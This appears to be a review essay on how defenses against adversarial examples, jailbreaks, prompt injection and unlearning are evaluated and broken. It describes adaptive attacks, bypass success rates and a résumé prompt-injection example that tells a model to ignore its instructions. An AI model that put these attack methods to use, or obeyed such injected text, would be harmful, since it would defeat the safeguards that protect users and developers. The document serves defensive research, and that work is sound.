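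Both of the defenses that held up use adversarial training. One is the version by Madry and colleagues, and the other is a variant that claimed only 16 percent accuracy with changes limited to 0.015, about half the usual limit. Athalye and colleagues attributed this low figure to proper testing, because the variant's developers ran a strong attack on their own defense and reported the remaining accuracy. The variant's claim was true, but it was a weak defense compared with Madry's method, which had over 70 percent accuracy at the same limit.

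### Thirteen defenses, 2020

Authors then began testing their defenses against adaptive attacks more often. Tramèr and colleagues put the share of defenses evaluated this way at close to zero in 2017, one third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They base the first two figures on the earlier re-tests, which covered ten detectors and nine conference papers rather than the whole field. "Nearly all" is also a high estimate for their own sample of thirteen defenses from three leading machine learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS). By their own descriptions, at least three of the thirteen papers had no explicit analysis of adaptive attacks. Even so, the improvement is large, and authors also became more willing to share code.

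| | 2017 | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods re-tested | 10 detectors | 9 defenses from ICLR | 13 defenses from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS |
| Share originally tested with adaptive attacks | Close to zero | One third | Nearly all |
| Code available to the re-testers | 3 of 10 | 4 of 9 | 13 of 13, some on request |
| Outcome | All evaded, one only at much greater distortion | 6 broken, 1 partly broken, 2 held | All 13 circumvented |

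All thirteen papers claimed white-box robustness, but Tramèr and colleagues circumvented every defense under the threat model its paper claimed. Twelve of the defenses protect image classifiers and one protects speech recognition. Tramèr and colleagues contacted all thirteen teams. One didn't respond, and the rest acknowledged that the attacks worked.

For these thirteen defenses, Wilson's formula gives a true failure rate of 77 to 100 percent among similar defenses, but that range is valid only for a random sample. Tramèr and colleagues instead chose defenses that illustrated different ideas, and took only one when they expected two to fail in the same way. They reported every defense they had selected, so they didn't leave out failed attacks.

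The attacks needed no new techniques and were simpler than the ones the original authors had tried. One defense combines several networks and trains them to disagree about the wrong answers. Its authors reported 48 percent accuracy when no color value changes by more than 0.01, using attacks that ran for ten steps. Tramèr and colleagues started from the authors' own code and kept adjusting the attack:

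| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| As in the original paper | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three attempts per image | 7% |
| A different kind of attack on the images that survived | 5% |
| Further attempts with that attack | 0% |

The classifier and threat model were the same in every row. A reader of the original paper would have known exactly which changes the attacker could make, but could not have known that ten steps were too few.

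In 2017, a detector's makers could leave open whether their attacker knew about the detector. By 2020, authors stated that the attacker knew everything and set a numerical limit on the changes to the image. Their accuracy figures still depended on an assumption they had neither stated nor established, that the attack they used in testing was about as strong as any the threat model allows.

Stating the limit on an attacker's changes helped, because it let others spot results that could not be right. One paper reported nearly 40 percent accuracy when every color value could move by half the full range. An attacker allowed that much change can turn every picture the same shade of gray, and then no classifier can do better than guess among ten labels. The paper presented a graph of this result as evidence that its robustness was genuine. Another paper claimed over 75 percent accuracy on handwritten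 digits when an attacker could change 55 pixels, although earlier research had found that changing 25 is enough to alter how people read a digit.

### A worked case: k-Winners-Take-All

*Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All* (Xiao, Zhong and Zheng, 2019) presents one of the thirteen defenses, which changes only a neural network's activation function. Each layer of a network produces a list of numbers, and the activation function determines what passes to the next layer. The usual one, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. k-Winners-Take-All, or k-WTA, keeps the $k$ largest numbers and replaces the others with zero.

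Suppose a layer produces 5, 3, 2.9 and −1, and $k$ is 2. Only the two largest numbers pass through, so the next layer receives 5, 3, 0 and 0. If a tiny change to the image raises 2.9 to 3.1, the next layer receives 5, 0, 3.1 and 0, and the output can jump. With ReLU, the same change would only have moved one number from 2.9 to 3.1. Xiao and colleagues proved that in a wide enough layer, even small changes to the input will very probably change which numbers pass through. The gradient describes the slope only up to the next jump, so it soon misleads an attack that follows it.

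The k-WTA paper acknowledges that its defense does not remove adversarial examples. It aims to make them "evasive rather than eliminated", meaning that the harmful changes would still exist but attackers would struggle to find them. The paper notes that Athalye and colleagues had beaten earlier defenses of this type by approximating the gradient. It reports no known smooth approximation of a k-WTA network and argues that the errors of any such approximation would build up from layer to layer.

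"Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All" claims that k-WTA improves white-box robustness, including worst-case robustness, whatever the training method. The attacker knows the network and, on CIFAR-10, may change each color value by at most 8/255. The paper tests the claim with four gradient-based attacks and a transfer attack, in which the attacker finds harmful changes on a different network and tries them on the target. In the paper's best setting, which keeps the largest tenth of the numbers in each layer, k-WTA did better than ReLU with both ordinary and adversarial training.

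The paper implicitly assumed that these attacks were the strongest available. It described transfer from a separately trained copy of the network as the strongest black-box attack and found it weaker than the gradient attacks, but it did not test attacks that query the defended network and learn from its outputs. Tramèr and colleagues considered this the most serious gap, because such attacks don't need a usable gradient and can match gradient attacks when they run for long enough. They also noted that the original attacks ran for only 20 to 40 steps, with no repeated attempts, and that two of them minimized a different measure of change from the one in the threat model. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020), a later study of several defenses, also describes the transfer test as weak and not adaptive.

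Tramèr and colleagues first ran a standard gradient attack for 400 steps, which found some harmful changes, apparently by luck. They then plotted how the output responds as an image changes and saw flat stretches separated by sudden jumps, so they decided to estimate the overall trend instead of the local slope. Their final attack runs for 100 steps, averaging across 20,000 randomly altered copies of the image at each step and limiting changes to the image to 8/255.

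| Training | ReLU, original test | k-WTA, original test | k-WTA, re-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 13.1% | 0% |
| Adversarial | 43.6% | 50.7% | 0.16% |

(Tramèr and colleagues give the original figure for adversarial training as 50.0 percent.)

Adding k-WTA to adversarial training appeared to improve robustness by seven percentage points but removed nearly all the protection. If the attack that makes the training images can't find harmful changes, the network never learns to resist them.

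The break falls within the stated threat model, so it refutes the claim. Xiao and colleagues claimed better worst-case robustness, which covers every attack that keeps to the limit, even though their abstract introduces the method as a defense against gradient-based attacks. The paper reaches "specified" on the four-grade scale. It falls short of "tested" because nobody had tried attacking the network by querying it, which an attacker who has the whole network can also do.

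### A precise game that few attackers play

A claim about 8/255 may not matter much to security, even if it is true. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argued that most defense papers study "toy games" unconnected to any specific security concern. For example, someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to get past software that recognizes copyrighted video. The streamer can crop the picture, add a large border or film a television screen, and viewers will put up with all of this as long as they can watch the fight. A defense against invisible changes to pixels wouldn't stop any of these methods.

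Gilmer and colleagues set out five sets of rules for what an attacker may submit. The strictest allows only changes that people cannot detect. The second allows obvious changes as long as the content survives. The third allows anything that looks like a normal input, and the fourth allows anything that contains a required payload, such as malware that still runs. The fifth has no restrictions. They don't object to studying any of these, but they ask researchers who justify their work by security to give at least one realistic example for the rules they chose.

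They also asked whether the attacker or the defender moves first. If attackers must settle on a method before the defender builds a detector, the defender can collect examples of their attacks and learn to recognize them. If the detector comes first, attackers can design around it. Many of the detectors re-tested in 2017 could work when the attacker moved first but failed when the defender did. Gilmer and colleagues suggested that clearer rules might have prevented that cycle of claims and refutations. Unclear rules also make some of those failures hard to classify, because a paper that claimed only to detect known attacks had made no claim about new ones.

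The main reply is that a precisely defined toy problem can at least be scored. Croce and colleagues, who run the RobustBench ranking, consider resisting small changes necessary but not sufficient for robustness. An attacker who can crop a picture can also make tiny changes to it, so a classifier that fails against tiny changes also fails against the more realistic attacker. The fixed limit on the size of changes also made the refutations of 2018 and 2020 possible. Under a rule such as "the picture must not look suspicious", Xiao and colleagues could have disputed whether the successful attacks counted.

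This reply answers a somewhat different complaint. Scoring makes it possible to tell whether a claim is true, but Gilmer and colleagues asked whether a true claim would protect anyone. A streamer who can film a television doesn't need invisible changes, so a defense that blocks them would not stop the streamer. The reply works better for research with aims other than stopping attackers, which Gilmer and colleagues exempted from their criticism. The 2019 guide by Carlini and colleagues includes one such aim, measuring how far machine perception still differs from human perception, even where machines are more accurate on ordinary images. Authors could settle much of the dispute by saying whether they are trying to stop an attacker and, if so, which one.

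Few papers on defenses against adversarial images seem to state their threat models and limitations. In *SoK*, a survey of attacks on image classifiers, Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024) found that a criticism made six years earlier "still partially holds". They saw a shift toward attackers who know less about the model and toward image changes that people can notice. They also judged that attack and defense papers had long neglected to specify precisely what the attacker knows.

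### Standard attacks and public rankings

If authors often test their own defenses with attacks that are too weak, one remedy is to test every defense with the same strong attack. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a suite of four attacks that needs no tuning. Three use the model's gradients, and the fourth only queries the model. Each attack runs only on the images that the model still classifies correctly after the previous attacks.

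AutoAttack corrects some common errors automatically. In an ordinary gradient attack, a researcher chooses the step size, and a bad choice can make a weak defense look strong. AutoAttack starts with steps twice as large as the maximum permitted change and checks its progress at intervals. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps have helped, or if the search has stalled, it halves the step size and returns to the best point found so far. In some networks, very large classifier scores make the gradient vanish, so one of AutoAttack's attacks uses a measure of success that doesn't depend on the scale of the scores. Croce and Hein showed on one such model that dividing the scores by a constant gave a much more accurate estimate of its robustness.

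Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. Accuracy under attack was lower than originally reported in all but two cases, and in all but one with a version using slightly more compute. For 13 models the drop was more than 10 percentage points. Some of those papers had tried to follow the 2019 guidelines for evaluating defenses, so written advice had not been enough to prevent overestimates.

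AutoAttack searches for new changes to each image on each model, unlike a static test set. But its methods are fixed and public, so a defense can resist them and still fail against an adaptive attack, one designed for that specific defense. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test. Tramèr and colleagues argued that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because no single strategy would have beaten all thirteen defenses they studied.

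RobustBench builds on the AutoAttack suite. Its maintainers run AutoAttack themselves instead of accepting authors' figures, and they flag results that look unreliable. They also invite outsiders to submit stronger attacks, and the ranking lists the lowest accuracy anyone has found for each model. By 2021 it contained more than 120 evaluations. The best CIFAR-10 model at the time had 66.56 percent accuracy with changes of up to 8/255, compared with 47 percent for Madry's adversarial training in the 2018 re-test. The newer model used extra training data, but researchers can still measure the gain under a fixed rule. Its accuracy under AutoAttack alone was 66.58 percent, so the additional attack lowered the figure by only 0.02 points, compared with a gap of about 50 points between the authors' test of k-WTA and a stronger one.

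RobustBench is this reliable partly because it excludes defenses that have zero gradients, use randomness, or solve an optimization problem for each image. These exclusions correspond closely to the three causes of obfuscated gradients. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that the rule may bias the ranking, and say they will relax it if someone finds a reliable standard test for the excluded types. Until then, researchers have to test such defenses with adaptive attacks, the tests that most often went wrong.

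Others have questioned the 8/255 limit. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) reports that simple detectors catch nearly all the images AutoAttack produces at that limit, and concludes that the attack would rarely succeed in practice. That conclusion calls for caution because AutoAttack is not designed to avoid detection. In the 2017 re-test, detectors that did well against such attacks failed once the attacker took the detectors into account.

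In 2025 and 2026, researchers who develop image defenses have a standard minimum test and a public ranking, but they still need someone to design an attack for their particular defense. New attack research doesn't necessarily include one. Fenaux and Kerschbaum gathered 83 papers on image attacks, focusing on those from 2022 onward, and none of the attacks used any information about a defense.

AI systems may eventually test defenses by attacking them. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could break published image defenses on their own. The system that did best on simplified, exercise-style defenses broke 75 percent of them but only 13 percent of the real ones. A stronger model broke 21 percent of the real ones. These figures date from March 2025, and newer models would probably do better. If models become good enough, authors could use them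 to run a serious adaptive attack before publishing, and reviewers could do the same before accepting a paper.

Many researchers have since moved on to language models. *Position* (2025), a critique of that work, observes that progress was slow even in defending against small changes to images, and that weak evaluations often held it back. It argues that the newer problems are less clearly defined and harder to solve and evaluate. A jailbreak defense has no equivalent of the 8/255 limit, so researchers have to explain in words what an attacker may do.

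## Defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection

In a jailbreak, the user tries to get around the developer's rules, while in a prompt injection a third party uses text to work against the user. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) describes an employer who has a language model score résumés from 1 to 10. An applicant adds a line in tiny print telling the model to ignore its instructions and answer 10. A filter that looks for dangerous material would let the line through, because the number 10 isn't harmful in itself. A defense against jailbreaks may therefore do nothing about prompt injection, so researchers need to state in their threat model which problem they cover.

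### Why the attacker is hard to specify

The formal definition of a jailbreak puts no limit on what the attacker may write. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK: Evaluating Jailbreak Guardrails for Large Language Models*, define the jailbreaker's aim as reaching

$$\sup_{P \in \mathcal{T}^{*}}\;\Pr_{R \sim \mathrm{LLM}(P)}\big[\mathrm{JUDGE}(R, G) = \text{True}\big]$$

Here $P$ is the prompt, $R$ the model's response, $G$ the harmful goal, and JUDGE a classifier that decides whether the response meets that goal. The attacker wants the prompt most likely to succeed and may choose it from $\mathcal{T}^{*}$, the set of all texts of any length. A limit on changes to the prompt would make little sense because a jailbreaker has no original prompt to stay close to, whereas an altered photograph of a cat still has to look like a cat.

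Prompt injection limits the attacker more naturally than jailbreaking does, because the attacker usually controls only text from outside sources and not the developer's instructions. The attacker can still write anything in that text.

The judge, usually a language model or a trained classifier, is another source of doubt. Nasr and colleagues found that such judges can be fooled, so they checked their successful attacks by hand.

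A threat model also needs a limit on the attacker's effort, and researchers haven't agreed on how to measure that effort. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^k$. A 5 percent success rate would become 99.4 percent after 100 attempts. Real attempts are not independent, since some requests are much harder to get through than others. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of how researchers evaluate language models, lists figures for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 that work out to 5 percent after one attempt and 63 percent after 100. The two figures may come from different tests, but the gap between 63 and 99.4 percent shows why readers can't calculate one rate from the other, so authors have to measure success at a stated number of attempts.

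### Twelve defenses, 2025

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues reported bypassing twelve published defenses, most of them with attack success rates above 90 percent. Most of the original evaluations had reported rates near zero. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Two of its members, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, had also worked on the re-tests of image defenses. The team chose the twelve defenses to cover a range of techniques, so the results don't give a failure rate for the whole field.

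They considered attackers at all three levels of access, from access to the model's internals to access to only its finished text. They assumed attackers at every level had ample computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defense works rather than how much effort it takes to break.

Their attacks fell into four categories: gradient-based attacks, like those used on image classifiers; reinforcement learning, in which an attacking model improves by trial and error; search, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites its most promising attempts; and attacks written by people.

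| Type of defense | How it works | Attack success in the re-test |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Adds instructions or markings to the prompt | Spotlighting 99%, Prompt Sandwiching 95%, RPO 98% |
| Training | Retrains the model to resist attacks | Circuit Breakers 100%, StruQ 100%, MetaSecAlign 96% |
| Filtering | Screens text with a separate classifier | PromptGuard 94%, Protect AI Detector 90%, Model Armor 90%, PIGuard 71% |
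| Secret knowledge | Runs a hidden check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about | MELON 89%, Data Sentinel over 80% |

(The figures for Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, MELON and the four filters are for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The Data Sentinel figure is the model's accuracy on the task the attacker wanted it to do.)

The success rate also depends on the model behind the defense. The search attack succeeded 75 percent of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini with no added defense, and 47 percent of the time with Spotlighting. Nasr and colleagues expected a larger budget to raise these rates too.

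The researchers left one group of defenses out of their test. In these defenses, which include a system called CaMeL, an AI agent sets its plan before it reads any outside text. An injected instruction then arrives too late to change the plan, so most of the attacks in the test would have been bound to fail against these defenses. But such an agent can't do tasks in which the next step depends on what it reads. These designs are an exception to the pattern because their protection comes from how the system is built and doesn't depend on a model recognizing an attack.

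The human attackers took part in an online competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. They didn't know which defenses, if any, were in place, so they knew less than attackers are assumed to know under Kerckhoffs's principle. Even so, at least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that the search attack also tried. The search succeeded in 69 percent of them, using up to 800 queries per scenario. This comparison favors the humans because it combines many people's attempts but counts only a single run of the search. The best individual who tried all 29 scenarios succeeded in 75 percent.

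The competition also shows how much the choice of measure matters. With MELON protecting one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, only 0.4 percent of submissions succeeded, compared with 11.1 percent without it. A paper could accurately report either an attack success rate of 0.4 percent or that attackers beat the defense, since at least one submission succeeded.

### What a static test set assumes

Nasr and colleagues found that when evaluations of language-model defenses go beyond static test sets, they usually use generic automated attacks with small budgets. Nasr and colleagues consider this worse than the practice in image research a decade earlier.

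Testing a defense on a static test set assumes that the attacker will not change strategy in response to the defense. A paper may describe the attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities in full without stating this assumption.

The re-test shows how misleading the resulting figure can be. AgentDojo is a benchmark that tests whether text planted in an AI agent's messages and files can misdirect it during office tasks, and it comes with a standard attack. On the tasks Nasr and colleagues selected, this attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even with no defense added, while their search attack succeeded 75 percent of the time. A filter that did nothing would therefore have had an attack success rate of zero when tested on GPT-5 Mini with the standard attack.

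The assumption that attackers will not adapt to a defense does no harm if authors state it. Readers can take into account a limitation such as "We tested attacks published before our defense, and the attackers did not adapt them."

### What four of the papers had claimed

StruQ has the clearest threat model of the four defenses considered here. It puts the developer's instructions and outside text in separate channels, removes any text from the outside channel that imitates the markers dividing the two, and trains the model to ignore instructions in that channel. Chen and colleagues state that the attacker can change the outside text in any way but cannot change the developer's instructions, and knows both those instructions and the format. The attack succeeds if the model obeys an instruction planted in the outside text.

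This statement covers the attacker's goal and capabilities, but not whether the attacker has the model's parameters, how many attempts are allowed, or whether the attacker designs attacks around StruQ. It therefore falls just short of "specified" on the four-grade scale. However, the paper is unusually open about its results. On Llama, an open model from Meta, StruQ cut the success rate of handwritten attacks to below 2 percent, but an attack that used gradients still succeeded 58 percent of the time. The paper describes StruQ as "not yet fully secure".

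The attack by Nasr and colleagues stayed within the stated threat model, because it added text only to the outside channel, and it succeeded in every case they tried. This result contradicts the paper's suggestion that the design is secure against most prompt injections. It hardly contradicts the rest of the paper, because a careful reader already knew that a capable attacker would succeed more often than not.

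Circuit Breakers made a much broader claim. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, retrain a model so that its internal states become useless for producing harmful text. The training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = c_s\,\max\big(0,\ \cos(h_{\text{old}}(x_s),\, h_{\text{new}}(x_s))\big) + c_r\,\big\lVert h_{\text{old}}(x_r) - h_{\text{new}}(x_r)\big\rVert_2$$

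where $x_s$ is harmful text, $x_r$ is ordinary text, and $h_{\text{old}}$ and $h_{\text{new}}$ are the internal states of the original and the retrained model. The first term falls to zero once the retrained model's states on harmful text point in a direction unrelated to the original ones. The second term keeps its states on ordinary text close to what they were. Training starts with all the weight on the first term and ends with equal weight on both.

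Zou and colleagues called the method "attack-agnostic" because it acts on the harmful output rather than the prompt, and claimed that it works against "powerful unseen attacks". On Llama 3 8B, average attack success fell from 38.1 to 3.8 percent across nine attacks and a test with no attack. The attacks were "unseen" in that they were not used in training, but the term does not imply that the attackers had studied the defense. The researchers chose the method's settings using static attack cases. The abstract and introduction refer to strong attacks and worst-case attackers but do not specify what the attacker knows about the defense or how long the attacker may try, so the claim as stated there rates only "named".

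A month later, *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn and Geisler, 2024) reached 100 percent success with a few simple changes to one type of attack that Zou and colleagues had tested. This attack alters the numbers that represent the input words inside the model, which nobody can do by typing into a chat window. Zou and colleagues had called it unrealistically strong. Nasr and colleagues later also reached 100 percent success using text prompts. Both attacks fall within the scope of the claim that the defense works regardless of the attack.

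*MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) calls its method a "provable defense" in its title. MELON runs an AI agent twice, once with the user's request and once with a neutral request that normally requires no action. If the agent takes the same action both times, the outside text probably caused it, and MELON raises an alarm. Nasr and colleagues point out that the defense implicitly relies on the attacker not knowing about the neutral request.

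An attack with full knowledge of MELON succeeded 95 percent of the time on Llama 3.3 70B. If MELON's claim depends on secrecy, that result doesn't contradict it. But the attack also succeeded 76 percent of the time with no knowledge of MELON, which counts against the claim whether or not it depends on secrecy. For image quilting, it was still unknown in 2018 whether the defense worked against an attacker who lacked the secret, because nobody had tested it.

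The claim for Spotlighting, which marks or encodes outside text so that the model can tell where it came from, is more modest. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, conclude that it "can significantly reduce the attack success rate across different scenarios". That sentence doesn't specify an attacker. The re-test refutes it if it is read as covering attackers who adapt, but not if it refers only to the attacks they ran.

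*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by Google researchers, gives a more useful limitation because it explains when and why a defense is likely to fail. The researchers tested a version of Spotlighting that inserts a marker after every eight characters. They found that it works mainly by breaking up the words of the planted instruction, and they warned that it would probably not work well against attacks in some languages.

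### JBShield: a test that nobody could repeat

By 2026, researchers proposing jailbreak defenses were more likely to know that they should test against adaptive attacks, and some reported doing so. JBShield blocks a prompt only if the model's internal states show two strong signals, one associated with harmful content and one with jailbreaking. The paper modifies an existing attack to target these signals and reports that the modified attack never succeeded against Llama 3 8B.

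Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, found neither a detailed description of this modified attack in the original paper nor public code for it. They designed their own, giving the attacker full knowledge of the model and the defense. Its success rate reached 53.4 percent against the detector and 30.7 percent against a second component, which steers the model toward safe answers. Recalibrating JBShield with different amounts of data left the success rate against the detector between 43.6 and 64.1 percent.

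The original paper claimed robustness to an attacker who targets the defense, so the break is within its threat model. As with many image defenses, a paper could report an adaptive test and still overstate its result because the test was too weak. In this case, readers couldn't judge how weak the test was.

Derya and Sunar started with 100 harmful requests, but their attack produced a candidate prompt for only 88. They calculated the 53.4 percent success rate from those 88, which makes 47 successes. A simpler version of the attack, aimed only at the detector, also succeeded 47 times, but it produced 94 candidates, so its rate was 50 percent. The final attack's rate is higher only because its denominator is smaller.

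JBShield also has to be calibrated separately for each family of jailbreaks, and Derya and Sunar note that the detector implicitly assumes the defender knows which family an incoming prompt belongs to. Someone running a public chatbot wouldn't know this.

Derya and Sunar state the threat model for their own defense, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV), much more completely. The attacker knows the model, the defense and its detection threshold, may add text to the end of a harmful request, and gets 600 rounds of optimization per request. Derya and Sunar attacked RTV under these rules and reported 7 percent success, using 13 times as much computation as their attack on JBShield. They also state that they tested only one model, and that RTV catches just 58 percent of prompts from a method that rewrites requests in fluent language. This paper reaches "tested". The 7 percent is still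 a lower bound, because a better attack could raise it and nobody else has yet tried.

### What a guardrail is allowed to read

Evaluators can also overstate how well a defense works. A guardrail is a separate filter placed in front of a model, so a refusal can come from either one. Papers usually report the combined result and credit it to the guardrail. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) counted the two kinds of refusal separately, which is easy to do because the guardrail always blocks with the same fixed message.

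They tested one guardrail, WildGuard, with two open models and 100 harmful requests per test, and changed only the text that the guardrail received.

| What the guardrail reads | Blocked by the guardrail | Refused by the model | Guardrail's share of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| A harmless placeholder, because the request is in an image | 0 | All refusals | 0% |
| The disguised request, as the attacker sent it | 28 to 30 | 34 to 44 | 41 to 45% |
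| The plain request behind the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

The last row cannot happen in a deployed system, because if the guardrail could recover the plain request from the disguised one, the attack would already have failed. An evaluator can easily create this situation by accident, however, since benchmarks may store both versions side by side and the evaluation code may pass the wrong one to the defense.

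When the guardrail read only what the attacker had sent, it still lowered attack success by 9 to 20 percentage points, compared with 38 to 59 points when it read the plain request. The largest measured benefit of ECSO, a defense for models that accept images, fell from 63 points to 3 once Zhang and colleagues stopped giving it the plain request. They checked four other published codebases and a benchmark for the same problem, and found conditions that could cause it but no published figures that it had inflated. They therefore describe it as a hazard rather than a field-wide error.

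The four parts of a threat model all describe the attacker. A paper could state all four, run a strong adaptive attack, and still assume, without saying so, that the defense can read text it will never receive. The four-grade scale would not catch this. Authors can prevent it by stating what text each part of the defense receives and by separately counting what the guardrail blocked.

A comparison with the same model without the defense is just as necessary. In the AgentDojo tests by Nasr and colleagues, the standard attack on MetaSecAlign, a model already trained to resist injection, succeeded 1 percent of the time with Spotlighting and 5 percent without it. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting reduced the rate only from 30 to 28 percent.

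### What developers report, and a minimum standard

The same questions about attempts and budgets apply to companies' safety reports on the models they release. Ulurmak and Kurban examined the public evidence on ten models. They found single-attempt attack success rates for seven, but rates after 100 attempts for only two, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2. Readers can't directly tell how the other eight hold up against repeated attempts.

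The exercise is explicitly exploratory and uses a small, hand-picked sample. Two of its tables are also hard to reconcile, because one lists eight of the ten 100-attempt figures as estimates and the other marks only one. The finding that developers report single attempts much more often is plausible, but the exact shares are uncertain.

Ulurmak and Kurban recommend that anyone reporting on a defense state the number of attempts and conversational turns allowed, whether the attacks were adapted to the defense, how the judge was checked, and the exact model version. They also recommend reporting how often the defense refuses harmless requests and how much it slows the system down. Wang and colleagues found that evaluations of guardrails often overlook these drawbacks.

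FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization, has instead set a minimum level of resistance. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) defines this Minimal Standard for Safeguards. Under the standard, developers of the most advanced models should ensure that no known or easily discovered version of the listed jailbreaks can reliably elicit usable help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. The list has 67 components, mostly adapted from public sources, that can be combined in more than 100 million ways.

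The standard covers only static attacks. Timm and colleagues exclude methods that adjust an attack in response to the target, mainly because of the cost, and they state that meeting the standard "does not guarantee a secure model". The test has the same weakness as the static sets that Nasr and colleagues criticized, but Timm and colleagues disclose it. They conclude that a model that fails the test has weak safeguards, but one that passes may have weak safeguards too.

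They also estimated how much an attacker would have to spend. In July 2026, they tried 1,000 random combinations on each company's flagship model and counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than 75 percent of the harmful requests in at least one area. Finding one cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, even with another 500 combinations chosen by an expert. The estimates assume the attacker has FAR.AI's tools, so they are more useful for comparing models than for predicting what an attack would actually cost. Still, authors could use a dollar figure like this to state the attacker's budget in a threat model.

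### When a weak defense is worth having

A defense can be useful even if a skilled attacker can defeat it. Nasr and colleagues themselves accept that filters have practical value because they are easy to install and block some unsophisticated attacks. Their results for PIGuard with Gemini 2.5 Pro support this:

| | No defense | PIGuard |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo's standard attack succeeds | 30% | 0% |
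| Search attack succeeds | 100% | 71% |
| Median queries to the first success, where the search succeeded | 13 | 46 |
| Ordinary tasks completed | 74% | 39% |

PIGuard stopped the standard attack completely and made the search take longer. Someone protecting a low-risk system from copied prompts might want this protection, but few people would accept an agent that fails at nearly half the tasks it could otherwise complete.

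One objection is that unskilled attackers can copy from skilled ones. One person may find a prompt that gets past a filter and post it online for everyone else to use. Timm and colleagues expect widely circulated prompts to become less effective as companies patch them, so a simple filter may hold up if somebody keeps updating it. A filter that researchers release and never maintain is less likely to hold up.

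A paper on a jailbreak filter could state: "Our filter blocks prompts that were circulating publicly in March. We expect anyone who tests new prompts against it to get through within about 50 attempts." The claim is modest, but others can check it, and a successful adaptive attack would refute it only if it took far fewer attempts.

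## Unlearning in language models and concept erasure in image generators

Unlearning aims to remove unwanted knowledge from a language model, whereas a jailbreak defense tries to stop the model from revealing it. If unlearning works, even a successful jailbreak would produce nothing useful. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) make this argument in *The WMDP Benchmark* for knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. Concept erasure applies the same idea to image generators. After a developer erases "Van Gogh", for example, the generator should no longer be able to imitate his paintings. Developers use both methods because retraining a large model without the unwanted data costs too much.

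### What "removed" can mean

Researchers use "removed" for at least three different results, and each implies a different attacker.

| Meaning | How to test it | Attacker it implies |
|---|---|---|
| The model doesn't produce the material on ordinary prompts | Ask for it directly | Someone who asks plainly and then gives up |
| The model doesn't produce it under pressure | Try jailbreaks, rewordings and optimized inputs | Someone who can try many inputs but can't change the model |
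| The material is absent from the weights (the model's parameters) | Inspect the model's internal states, or retrain it briefly and see whether the material returns | Someone who has a copy of the model |

The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) draws similar distinctions. Its strictest level, true forgetting, requires a model equivalent to one retrained without the unwanted data. The level a developer needs depends on the purpose. According to the survey, suppressing the output is usually enough to stop a model from reproducing a copyrighted text, but hazardous knowledge calls for true forgetting.

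The same ambiguity appears in the formal definition of concept erasure. Kim and Qi (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, write the goal as

$$SD(y_{\text{erase}}) \notin \{x_{\text{erase}}\}$$

where $y_{\text{erase}}$ is a prompt that includes the unwanted concept, $SD$ is the image generator and $\{x_{\text{erase}}\}$ is the set of images typical of that concept. The formula covers only prompts that include the concept. Elsewhere in the survey, however, Kim and Qi describe erasure as preventing the concept "across all inputs". A generator that refuses to imitate Van Gogh by name, but does so when the prompt describes his brushwork, satisfies the formula and not the description.

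### What unlearning papers say about their attackers

Researchers usually test unlearning with two sets of questions. The forget set covers what the model should no longer know, and the retain set covers what it should still know. Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Position: LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress*, looked at 72 unlearning papers from 2024, taken from a public online list. About 59 of them (82 percent) use this kind of test. Two benchmarks, TOFU and WMDP, appear in 31 percent of the papers.

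Thaker and colleagues also write that most unlearning papers do not explicitly state a threat model. This is the most direct statement about disclosure in unlearning research, but they give no count to support it and no rule for deciding whether a paper states a threat model. They surveyed the 72 papers to find out which test sets researchers use, and they don't say whether "most" refers to those papers. The statement is best read as the judgment of researchers who know the field well.

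Without stated threat models to test against, Thaker and colleagues assumed the weakest attacker they considered reasonable. This attacker asks clear questions in English about the benchmark's own subject. Unlearning methods failed even though the attacker has no access to the weights, has no software for optimizing prompts, and does not use meaningless strings of characters.

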